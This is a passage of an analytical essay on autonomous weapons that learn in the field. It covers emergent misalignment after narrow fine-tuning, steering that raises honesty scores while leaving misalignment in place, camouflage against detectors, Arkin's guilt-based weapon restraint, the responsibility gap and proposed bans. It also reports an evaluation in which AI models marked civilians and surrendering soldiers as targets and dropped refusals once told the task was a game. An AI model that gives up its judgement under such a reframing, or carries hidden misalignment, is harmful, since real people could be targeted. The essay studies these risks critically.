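Steering made the damaged model more honest on the test than the original, but it removed at most about half of the misalignment, so anyone who checked only for honesty would have approved a model that was still misaligned.

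The spread from one subject to others has a simple counterpart in the two-parameter detector. A learning step on the real gun raised the tractor's score from 0.38 to 0.55, although no tractor was in the training data. For a small step, the change in the score f of any object q after training on an example t is approximately

Δf(q) ≈ −η ∇f(q) · ∇E(t)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With η at 0.5, the tractor's measurements of 0.1 and 0.9, and the earlier gradient of −0.512 and −0.32, the change is 0.5 × (0.0512 + 0.288), or about 0.17, which matches the actual rise. The tractor's score moved because the tractor and the gun both have hot engines, so both scores depend on the parameter for heat, and training on one input also affects other inputs that rely on the same parameters.

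Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar overlap inside language models. They measured activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for a given input, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shift in activations on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the shift on the evaluation prompts. The resulting misalignment was broad but uneven, and activations from before the fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the later answers would be. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broader misalignment.

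How far these results apply to weapons depends on the kind of model the army starts with. Bad examples can worsen the scores of a small detector trained only to score pictures of vehicles, as the tractor showed, but the detector has no other behavior for them to affect, such as giving financial advice or being honest. Both papers studied language models, so extending their results to such detectors would be a guess. The results are more relevant to a general-purpose model that an army has fine-tuned to pick targets. If hurried staff had approved reckless strikes in its training data, the model might also become worse at estimating civilian harm or reporting its own mistakes. That is an extrapolation too, because bad financial advice is a different subject from bad targeting, but the experiments give a reason to test for it.

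Many detectors fall between these cases. Developers often take a large image model and retrain part of it for a new job, which is called transfer learning. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a system built to recognise vehicles for self-driving cars and later adapted to military aircraft. Because the retraining changes only a small part of the network, they argue, weaknesses in the original are likely to remain. If the original is public, an enemy can download it and look for them. Anyone who claims that a weapon has "one task" should therefore specify whether its software learned only that task or was adapted from a model that had learned many.

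Drexler's argument depends on the same distinction. He holds that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a bounded job. For example, a machine translation system may draw on history and chemistry, but it only turns one text into another. The fine-tuning results do not refute this, because developers train a translation system on translation at every stage. They do show that assigning a narrow job to an existing general-purpose model is a weaker safeguard than building a narrow model.

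### Surrender and other missing context

The detector's narrow task protects it but also leaves it without information it may need. Like the five written conditions, the detector makes no allowance for a crew that climbs out to surrender. It scores only the gun, so the score is the same whether the crew are loading a shell, standing with their hands up or lying too badly wounded to fight. More training on guns will not fix this, and a million tests on pictures of guns would not reveal it.

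Feldman and colleagues make the more general point that a weapon system must identify its context and the rules of engagement that apply there, but "designers cannot foresee all potential contexts". A training exercise between allies can look like a war, and in wartime the same vehicles may be escorting an enemy envoy to a peace conference. Amodei raised a similar objection in February, writing that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day.

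Supporters of narrow machines can reply that people should supply the context. Feldman and colleagues describe how the US Navy does this with Aegis, the combat system on many of its warships. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can activate. The machine doesn't have to recognise a peace conference, because the people around it can do so and change the package. The method suits a ship with a crew aboard. The drone's operators can choose a sensible box before launch, but if the gun crew surrender in minute 20, nobody can send new instructions to a drone that has no radio link.

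Developers could instead train a second detector to recognise raised hands, white flags and wounded people, but the camera would limit how well it worked. If the image of the camera's 200-metre strip is 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 5 centimetres and a raised arm is about two pixels thick. A general-purpose model would face the same limit despite its broader knowledge of what surrender means because, as Drexler observes, no system can perform a task that requires information absent from its inputs.

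Where the picture is clear enough, a broader model might still do better, because it may have learned from many sources what people look like when they give up, and might recognise ways of surrendering that no trainer thought to include. The safest way to use it would be to let it cancel attacks but never start them. Drexler makes the related suggestion that models trained to predict human approval could flag problems in other systems' plans. If the drone attacks only when the detector recognises a gun and the broader model does not cancel the attack, every attack it makes is one the detector alone would have made. A misaligned broader model could wrongly cancel or allow attacks, but it could not add a target.

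In the earlier example of three guns among 150 civilian vehicles, the rule picked out an average of 2.4 guns and 1.5 civilian vehicles. Suppose a broader model blocks 60% of those civilian vehicles and wrongly blocks 10% of the guns. That would leave 2.16 guns and 0.6 civilian vehicles, reducing the share of wrong choices from about 38% to about 22%. These numbers are invented, and even the lower error rate is alarming. The improvement could also tempt commanders to send drones to villages they would otherwise avoid. Feldman and colleagues warn that people who regularly use an automated system come to trust it so much that they hand over responsibility without noticing.

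The broader model is also hard to fit into the drone. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes, too much for a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars, like those in the Russian drones. A smaller model would fit but would probably contain less information about people and their behaviour. The large one could run on a server and radio the drone to warn against an attack, but an enemy can jam the radio, which is partly why armies want autonomous drones. The developers would have to choose whether the drone attacks when the link fails, which leaves the crew with their hands up unprotected, or holds fire, which lets any enemy with a jammer stop it.

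## The case for weapons that go on learning in the field

Testers can approve a frozen detector only for guns that resemble those in their test images, and the enemy can change how its guns look. People who want weapons to learn in the field argue that every new decoy, jammer or coat of paint makes a frozen model perform a little worse than it did in testing, and that nothing aboard the drone detects the decline. They therefore do not consider a weapon that misidentifies more each week the safe choice, even if its parameters have not changed since it passed testing.

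Feldman and colleagues, two of whom worked for the defence contractor ASRC Federal, want AI systems that adapt continuously to their users' needs. They argue that opposing commanders can't predict a battlefield with certainty because each keeps changing it while the other tries to understand it. The best AI systems train for days on enormous sets of data, which is too slow for these conditions. Feldman and colleagues would also have developers keep modifying or rebuilding their models, so that an enemy who captured one copy would learn little about the next. This precaution is reasonable, since Ukrainian specialists could read the code in the Russian drone from Zaporizhzhia.

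Feldman and colleagues would have users adjust the system's behaviour and confirm the changes, and they concede that a more adaptable classifier is easier for an enemy to manipulate. Their argument supports frequent updating under human oversight. The case for a drone that changes its own model while flying over the battlefield also requires evidence that updates from elsewhere arrive too late.

### Striped trucks

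By June 2026 Russian forces were painting zebra stripes on military trucks. Ukrainian drones had been hitting such trucks up to 200 km behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the images in the training data. This is distribution shift that the enemy causes on purpose. A person still recognizes the trucks at once, but a classifier, Humphreys said, would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern again. A truck painted with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

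The experts explained why the stripes should work but gave no detection rates from before and after the stripes were added, so their effectiveness is unclear. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the effect depends on the quality of the drones' sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drones also carry thermal cameras. Most of the drones also had human operators, who might spot a truck that the software missed. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote operators still fly battlefield drones.

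A drone on its own has no such help, and if it fails to recognize a truck, it flies on with its warhead. In the earlier example of three guns among 150 civilian vehicles, about 38% of the detector's choices were wrong. If new paint halved its success with guns and changed nothing else, it would pick out an average of 1.2 guns and still 1.5 civilian vehicles, so about 56% of its choices would be wrong. A drone that searches until it finds something to attack would then be more likely to hit a tractor, even though its detector is no more likely to mistake any given tractor for a gun. This is the best support for the claim that a weapon whose accuracy decays is dangerous as well as useless.

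Updating can also make things worse. Suppose the enemy stops painting its trucks and moves its ammunition in ordinary white vans. A detector that learns from this will give all white vans higher scores, which makes it more dangerous. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy gave RFE/RL a similar warning that an algorithm trained on military buses must not extend what it has learned to school buses. Learning can restore a detector's ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones only while the two still look different on camera.

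### How Ukraine retrains its drones

Ukraine responds to new camouflage by retraining its models between missions. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the country opened a portal that gives allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat footage. More than five terabytes arrive every day. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that these companies train models in a related system, the Brave1 Dataroom, and focus especially on interceptors that chase Russian attack drones. The ministry has also opened a training platform called Avengers Labs, described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*.

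An official told UNITED24 Media that the developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training on the footage takes place, and that they cannot copy the data out. The training runs on servers far from any explosive, and people decide when a new version is ready to load.

Estimates of how long the two sides take to adapt have shortened during the war. When the Estonian company KrattWorks sent its first reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in mid-2022, its managers expected to have about six months before having to rethink the design, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. By the summer of 2025 the analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis, put the cycle for new drones and new defences at between two weeks and three months. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study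 for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, also measures the cycle in weeks. Ukrainian industry can sometimes match that pace. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the judgement that a product can go from prototype to the front "within weeks".

These figures cover whole drones, or the whole contest between new weapons and the defences against them, so they do not show how long it takes to use a photograph of a striped truck to improve the detector on drones in the field. Brave1, the government body behind much of this work, told RFE/RL that it was adapting continuously but would not discuss specifics.

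Much of the adaptation also has little to do with learned software. In the autumn of 2025 Russian vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones could not see through. Learning could not have fixed this, and Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras. CEPA credits them with ending the Russian advantage. Russian gains fell from a peak of about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December to about 10 by the end of the month, though other causes may have contributed.

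The contest over radio was similar. Molloy reports that small attack drones mostly used two frequency bands in 2023, 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Both sides also began steering drones through long glass fibres, which jammers cannot affect. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio systems that diagnose jamming as it happens and switch channels automatically. A written rule can produce this kind of in-flight adaptation.

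Organisation can slow an army down as much as technology does. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that tactical leaders thought Russia had moved slightly ahead in adapting its tactics, partly because it records new methods more systematically and shares them along the whole front. A drone that learned by itself would not fix a brigade's failure to share its solutions with neighbouring brigades.

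### How much a faster update is worth

A simple model shows what an army gains from shorter delays. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the enemy changes its appearance every T days, and developers need R days after each change to get a corrected detector into the drones. The detector is then out of date for R days in every T, so the share of the time for which it is current is

1 − R/T

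as long as R is no greater than T. If R is greater, the enemy has always moved on before the update arrives. The table takes the two ends of Bendett's range as values of T, which is generous to the argument for speed, since his estimate covers more than camouflage.

| Delay before the update, R | Enemy changes every 14 days | Enemy changes every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 67% |
| 7 days | 50% | 92% |
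| 1 day | 93% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

Against an enemy who changes every two weeks, cutting the retraining delay from a week to a day raises the share of time a weapon is up to date by 43 percentage points, while cutting it further to an hour adds fewer than 7. Most of the benefit comes from retraining quickly, and a weapon that learns on board can add only the rest.

Real enemies do not make changes at regular intervals. If changes come at random, T days apart on average, and an update takes R days, the probability that the detector is current is e^(−R/T), the chance that no change has happened in the last R days. With T at 14, a seven-day update gives 61%, compared with 50% for regular changes, and a one-day update still gives 93%. The model also treats an outdated detector as useless, whereas stripes might only lower its success rate with trucks from 90% to 60%. In that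 case, if the enemy changes regularly every 14 days, the average success rate would be 75% with a seven-day update and about 88% with a one-day update.

The delay R is the total time it takes to notice the new paint, collect pictures of it, label them, train the model, test it and load it. Learning in the field would save the time spent sending data back and new versions out. Most of the remaining saving would come from skipping the labelling and testing, which are the steps where people check what the machine has learned.

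### When only the weapon itself could learn in time

Retraining between missions cannot keep a weapon current if the enemy changes while the weapon is out of reach. For example, a mine might wait on the sea floor for 180 days without contact while enemy submarines change how they sound every 30 days. Its library of submarine sounds would be current for only the first 30 days, or 17% of its time in place. Retraining faster ashore would not help, because the updated library could not reach the mine.

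But the mine also has very little to learn from. It may hear one submarine in six months, or none, and nobody tells it whether a sound it ignored came from a warship or a whale. The example drone has a similar problem. In its half hour it covers 7 square kilometres and might see three guns, whereas Humphreys spoke of thousands of images. If it attacks one, the explosion destroys the computer that could have learned from the result. Feldman and colleagues mention that the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing 29 million games against itself over about 40 days. They add that people can shorten such training by guiding it, but nobody can guide a drone that has no radio link.

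An army collects far more images than any single weapon. Molloy puts Ukraine's use of drones in 2025 at over 200,000 a month, or about 6,700 a day. If one flight in 100 filmed a striped truck and yielded 50 usable frames, the army would have more than 3,000 pictures by the evening. People could label them quickly, since the disguise does not fool a human eye. The pictures would be stored on a server that the people labelling them can use, so the server is the natural place to do the learning.

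Reusable weapons get the most feedback. A ship's gun, for example, may fire at dozens of incoming drones in a night and can track what it hit. Such a gun is back within reach of its developers by morning. Onboard learning is most needed where contact with developers is rare, but in most of those places a weapon gets few examples and no feedback on whether it was right.

A large group of drones that fights for several days under heavy jamming and shares what it sees may be an exception, because it could have both a real need to learn and a fair amount of data to learn from. An army that expected such a fight would have the strongest reason to want drones that learn in the field. It would still need a source of correct answers for them to learn from that the enemy could not easily fake.

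Some functions are also easier to adapt than others. A drone with a bent wing can constantly measure whether it is flying level, so it gets plentiful, reliable feedback on its steering. It gets no comparable feedback on whether the object it just attacked was a self-propelled gun. An army could therefore allow learning in flight control and forbid it in target recognition, and would lose little of the benefit of learning against a changing enemy.

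### Arkin's rule for learning in one direction

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a form of adaptation that can only make a robot more restrained. He and Patrick Ulam published it as Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*. The fuller account is in Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. It works alongside an "ethical governor", a program that compares each proposed attack with written prohibitions taken from the laws of war and blocks the ones that break them. The adaptor deals with attacks that the governor allowed and that went wrong anyway:

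1. Before firing, the robot estimates the harm the attack will do to civilians, friendly forces and civilian buildings.
2. After firing, it estimates the actual harm, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the robot adds to a stored number called guilt. Criticism from operators can also raise the number.
4. Each class of weapon has a limit, with the lowest limits for the most destructive classes. When guilt passes a limit, the robot switches that class off for the rest of the mission.
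5. At a maximum, it switches off every weapon and can only do other work, such as reconnaissance, until people have reviewed what happened.

Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the system. Arkin and colleagues are clear that the word refers to a variable and that the robot feels nothing. The amount to add after an attack is

a(β − θ), where β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ

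Here n₁ is the number of friendly casualties and n₂ the number of civilian casualties. The variables n₃ and n₄ measure civilian casualties and damage to buildings, respectively, beyond what the target's military importance allowed. Each σ is a weight, τ comes from the operator, and θ is a threshold that people set for the robot at the start. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the mission becomes more important.

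In a simulation, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun, and its maximum guilt was 100. It dropped a bomb on an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian harm. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. With a at 0.75, and the operator and threshold terms left out, the increase was

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Friendly casualties have infinite weight, so a single one would disarm the robot. (When there are none, the calculation treats zero times infinity as zero, although the product is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.) The guilt total passed the limit for bombs, so the helicopter continued with missiles only. Its next attack killed more civilians than it had forecast, which raised guilt to the maximum and deactivated all its weapons.

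The design is appealing because its errors make the helicopter less likely to attack. An enemy could disarm it by faking civilian deaths, which is a real military drawback, but could not use the adaptor to make it attack more. Arkin and colleagues argue that a machine that can disarm itself after an unexpected event is better than one that cannot, and that modest claim seems right.

The weights are much harder to defend. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose them arbitrarily to show that the idea could work. Under the scaling factor, the same bombing would add 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance, although the harm to the victims is the same. The trigger in the third step measures the gap between the forecast and actual harm, rather than the harm itself. If the robot forecasts 40 civilian deaths, the governor permits the attack and 40 people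 die, the gap is zero and the robot's own assessment adds nothing.

Taking weapons away does not correct the mistake that made it necessary. If the helicopter wrongly identified its first target, it will go on to misidentify others and attack them with a smaller missile. The second attack in the simulation also shows how a restriction can come too late. The classes rank weapons by destructive power, but a heavy guided bomb may sometimes endanger fewer bystanders than a long burst from a gun.

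An operator can override the system and restore the robot's weapons by accepting responsibility and submitting to a later review. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He also said he did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use his system. The part that would turn lessons from one mission into new prohibitions for the next had not yet been built, and the system had been tested only in simulation.

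The adaptor does not learn under the earlier test, because a crew could wipe its memory and recover the software that the testers had. It stores one number and applies a written formula to it. Someone who insists on frozen weapons could consistently accept it, and would only have to test the formula along with everything else.

The rule is more interesting as a limit on weapons that do learn. Let A₀ be the set of objects that the tested version of a drone would attack, and A₁ the set after it has learned something. One-way learning requires

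A₁ ⊆ A₀

so that everything in the new set was also in the old one. Developers could enforce this by giving a second, learning detector the power that the broader model had in the discussion of surrender, to veto the frozen detector's choices and nothing more. The drone could then learn to ignore a new kind of wooden decoy. It could not learn to attack a self-propelled gun in new paint that the frozen detector missed, because that would enlarge the set. So the rule permits the safer half of what supporters of learning in the field want, and refuses the half that the argument from a changing enemy needs most.

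Even the safer half can lead to a wrongful death if the drone has only one warhead. Suppose its frozen detector would attack both a gun in the first field and a tractor with an auger in the third. The tested version would be destroyed attacking the gun and never reach the tractor. But if the learning detector wrongly vetoes the attack on the gun, the drone flies on and attacks the tractor, killing a farmer who would otherwise have lived, even though it has obeyed the rule at every step. To prevent this, a veto would have to end the drone's mission, or at least count towards a limit after which it flew home.

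### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Even when no enemy interferes, software that learns continually can forget what it knew and can lose the capacity to learn more, both well-known weaknesses.

The two-parameter detector shows how this forgetting can happen. After its first learning step, its parameters were 0.456 and 0.56, and it gave the real gun, with measurements of 0.8 and 0.5, a score of 0.64. Suppose the enemy now sets out decoys with a wooden barrel and a strong heater, measuring 0.6 and 0.8. The detector gives them a score of 0.72, high enough for the drone to attack. Suppose also that the drone somehow learns that the correct score is 0, meets only decoys for a while, and repeats the learning step until their score reaches 0. The parameters end up at about 0.023 and −0.017, which give the real gun a score of 0.01. The drone no longer attacks decoys, but it also fails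 to recognise real guns.

The model could have learned to score both correctly, since parameters of 2.35 and −1.76 would give the gun a score of 1 and the decoy a score of about 0. The learning step did not find them because it reduced only the error on the latest example, and for a while every example was a decoy. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. That is easy for a server with an archive of footage, but a small drone would have to carry part of the archive and use power to retrain on it in flight.

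Loss of plasticity, the second weakness, is harder to notice. Many networks pass their intermediate results through a function that turns any negative number into 0. Suppose the detector does this with its score, and that one bad step has left both parameters negative, say at −0.1 and −0.2. Since measurements are never negative, every object now scores 0. A small change in the parameters leaves the score at 0, so the gradient of the error is 0 as well, and the learning step becomes

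w_new = w_old − η × 0 = w_old

Some units in a large network can stop learning, however many examples of guns the trainers show them. This is only one way a network can lose its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues described this loss in deep-learning systems in *Nature* in 2024. Developers who retrain on a server can avoid it by starting again from fresh parameters, but a drone that did so in flight would have no working detector until it had finished retraining.

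Research on software that adapts while it runs also offers less help than the name suggests. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviewed 109 papers on systems such as cloud services that adjust to changing demand. Most of the systems learned from examples with known answers or from feedback on their own actions. Only a few learned without either, as a drone over hostile territory would often have to do. Even for these non-weapon systems, the review listed "managing the effects of learning" as an open challenge. The review is five years old, and better methods may have appeared since. But in September 2026, the commentary in Homeland Security News Wire still treated military AI that adapts to battlefield data as a coming challenge.

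### Whether any weapon already does this

No public account of the drones in Ukraine documents a weapon that changes its own model during a mission. In the systems that come closest, an operator chooses the target and the drone then flies itself into it. The American-made Hornet, whose operator may choose an object that AI has flagged, works this way, and so does Russia's Tyuvik, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia's Lancet munition has changed a great deal over the war, but the improvements the US Army War College lists are better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video, all of which engineers fitted between flights.

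Armies keep such details secret, and an observer on the ground would struggle to tell a drone that had learned in flight from one that had new software loaded that morning. The strongest evidence would be a captured computer whose parameters differed from those of others in the same batch in ways its flight could explain. The Ukrainian specialists who opened the drone from Zaporizhzhia have reported no such differences.

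## The case against machines that kill, whether they learn or not

The cases for fixed programs, frozen models and learning in the field all assume that a machine can be allowed to choose what to attack if its software is good enough. Many opponents of autonomous weapons reject that assumption. They argue mainly that nobody can fairly be blamed when such a machine kills wrongly, and that a machine cannot understand what it takes from a person it kills. The argument about blame was first made about machines that learn, but the argument about understanding applies equally to a program with five written conditions and a model with 70 billion parameters.

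### Nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper on civilian machines, *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what they control. A person is responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and are free to choose differently. A manufacturer who sells a machine with a manual passes control to the operator, who is then responsible for what the machine does as long as it works as the manual describes. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible.

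One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that records how each stretch of ground looks and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to choose its route. Suppose it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He does not call for a ban, because he thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines.

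The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a stricter conclusion about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The weapon's designers cannot, because they built it to act on its own and could not foresee what it would do.
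3. The commander cannot, because he does not control its choices after he sends it out.
4. The machine cannot, because it does not suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is a candidate.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) imagines a weapon that has already fought in the Caucasus accompanying a squad through a city, with orders to strike any sniper nest it detects. It fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house because snipers in the Caucasus often used similar houses, and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a bad place for a sniper. The general, the major and the lieutenant who sent the weapon had all used the same model before without incident.

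Scherer observes that a soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other. An officer using a weapon that learns would also need "unit familiarity", Scherer's term for knowing what that particular weapon had learned in earlier battles. The designers cannot supply this knowledge, because the weapon's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves them. Military law holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of them, and Scherer doubts that a court could find that any of the three officers met this test.

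Their clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The lieutenant had given the same order to other units of the same model, but each had learned from different battles, so he was in effect relying on his experience with different weapons.

### What freezing would change

Freezing the detector solves the problem of unit familiarity, because an officer who knows one drone with a given version of it knows every drone with that version, as with howitzers. Matthias defines a learning machine as one that changes its own rules during operation, so a frozen detector doesn't qualify. Some critics would ban only machines that learn. Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots* quotes the security scholar Heather Roff, who wants an outright ban on sophisticated learning machines on the battlefield.

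But people still cannot read the parameters of a frozen neural network, a weakness that Matthias also points out. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a study of military AI under the laws of war, concludes that using fully opaque AI could be illegal because people can neither foresee nor explain what it does. If the responsibility gap comes from opacity, a frozen detector leaves one too.

A hand-written program that doesn't learn can also leave a responsibility gap. When the drone with five written conditions kills a farmer towing a grain auger, nobody is to blame if no reasonable programmer would have thought of grain augers.

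Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, society shares the loss and blames no one. Ordinary weapons also cause blameless deaths, for example when a well-made fuse fails for reasons nobody could have found. If Sparrow's first premise required someone to blame for every death, it would rule out artillery. Sparrow needs to show that a machine's mistake is worse than an accident, and he does so by considering acts that would be war crimes if a soldier committed them. That comparison suits a sophisticated machine that weighs reasons for killing, but it fits the example drone poorly, because measuring a tube wrongly is closer to a fuse failing than to a soldier committing murder.

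### Blame for taking the risk

The third premise is also doubtful. Schieman, in a paper on Sparrow's argument, grants that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do. The commander chose to send the drone, and he may have known enough about it to answer for the result.

Suppose testing shows that each flight of a frozen drone has a 1% chance of killing a civilian. A commander who orders one flight has no reason to expect a civilian death. If he orders 200, the chance that at least one kills a civilian is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. He cannot foresee which flight will kill someone or who will die, but he knows the risk he is accepting and can fairly be held responsible for it.

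If the drone learns in the field, he does not know the risk either, because the 1% applied only to the version the testers had. This ignorance looks more like a fault than the excuse it is in Sparrow's argument, because someone who knows he cannot predict a dangerous thing and releases it among people anyway is reckless.

Matthias partly supports this. He notes that the maker of a lift that learns might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, and that a machine that learns by trial and error cannot improve without making errors. A lift's error might leave an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, but a weapon's error could be an attack on the wrong house. Anyone who fields a weapon that learns this way has accepted such errors in advance.

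This reply narrows the gap but does not close it. Sending out a weapon recklessly is a lesser wrong than murdering ten people, so the blame may seem too small for the deaths. And a lieutenant who has good reason to believe the weapon is safe is not reckless. The blame then passes to the testers, buyers and generals who assured him, each of whom may have made only a small mistake. An army could name one officer in advance to answer for everything the weapon does, in line with the Geneva expert group's position that legal duties fall on people and not machines. That would ensure that someone was punished, but not that the person deserved it, as Sparrow requires.

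The responsibility argument therefore depends more on whether the weapon learns than many opponents of autonomous weapons would like. It is a good reason not to let weapons learn in the field, but a much weaker reason to ban a weapon that no longer learns and whose error rate people have measured.

### Killing without understanding

The dignity argument, which does not depend on blame, is that soldiers may sometimes kill, but the decision must come from someone who understands what a life is and could decide to spare it. A machine compares measurements with a threshold. More training might improve the measurements, but the machine would still not know that it was ending a life.

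Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued in November 2026 that machines "cannot understand the value of human life" and that nobody can hold an object accountable, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for states to reconsider a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. On the same blog in August 2026, the Jesuit scholastic Eberechukwu Owuamanam added in *The machines must not choose who dies* that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it.

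Stop Killer Robots uses the phrase "digital dehumanisation" for technology that reduces human value, and wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes its aim of building social norms against killing by machines in policing and border control as well as in war.

One objection is that a shell does not understand what a life is either. Supporters of the argument can reply that the gunner does. But a gunner who fires at a map reference 15 km away knows nothing about the individuals there, and the operator of the example drone has likewise decided that any self-propelled gun in the box is a target. Both have made a general decision about people they will never see. The gunner, however, chooses where the shell should land, while the drone's operator leaves part of that choice to software.

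This difference seems small when the drone is looking for guns, but it is much larger when a machine selects which people in a street to kill. Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016) and concluded that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. It rejects both Sparrow's responsibility argument and the related claim, from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.

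### Would machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers?

The dignity argument is harder to defend if machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. *Algorithmic fog of war* summarises the claim that machines may be more accurate and that many violations by soldiers come from emotion, irrationality and bias. Arkin is a well-known advocate of this view. According to OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*, a hostile Korean report on the Geneva talks, the United States also argues that good use of autonomy can reduce civilian harm.

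If soldiers would kill 30 civilians in 1,000 attacks and machines would kill 20, refusing to use the machines would mean ten more civilian deaths. Someone who refuses on grounds of dignity has to accept those deaths. The civilians themselves might well prefer the lower risk, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Those figures are invented, and the real ones could go the other way. Some recent evidence is discouraging. La Notizia's *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia* reports that Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, gave 14 of them drone images in November 2026. The models repeatedly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. They rarely refused, and when one did, telling it that the exercise was a game almost always changed its answer. The tests show that a general-purpose model, like a frightened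 soldier, may lack restraint. However, they involved no real weapons, and the report gives no results for soldiers looking at the same images, so we can't tell from them which would do better.

Soldiers' fear is also a poor reason to remove people from the decision to kill. A soldier may shoot too soon because he thinks he is about to die, but the operator of a remotely controlled drone is in no such danger. Remote control therefore gives most of the benefit of removing fear while leaving the decision to a person. The remaining argument for autonomy is that an autonomous weapon can keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, which is a military advantage rather than a humanitarian one.

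The Nation's *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, a 2018 opinion piece, replies that machines without fear or anger would also lack mercy and would not hesitate if ordered to kill everyone in a village. The article adds that armies may use force more readily when their own people are safe. This could cancel the benefit of better accuracy, so a fair comparison has to count attacks that would not have happened without the machines. If soldiers made 1,000 attacks and killed 30 civilians, while machines killed only 20 per 1,000 attacks but made 2,000 attacks, the machines would kill 40.

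### A ban on weapons that target people

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC called for a treaty with two bans. One would cover weapons whose users cannot predict the outcome of using force, because of either the weapon's design or something that happens during use. The other would cover weapons that deliberately target human beings. A weapon that learns in the field could easily fall under the first ban. The second would apply whether the software learned or followed hand-written rules.

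That second ban would cover the Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar described earlier, if its developer's account is true, because the drones' targets apparently included soldiers. It probably would not cover the Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia, also described earlier, because the drone was reportedly targeting propane tanks and not the people it killed. It also would not cover the example drone, even though there is a crew inside the gun.

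Someone who believes that no machine should kill a person therefore needs more than a ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposes such a ban, but would also require meaningful human control over the use of every other autonomous weapon. If that control meant approving each strike, the example drone would need a radio link to fly its mission, but if it meant only choosing the target type, area and time limit, the drone could fly as before.

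The proposal has made little progress. According to OhmyNews, the expert group's September report left out the ban on targeting people. The ICRC renewed its call for both bans after the November conference.

### What to say about a landmine

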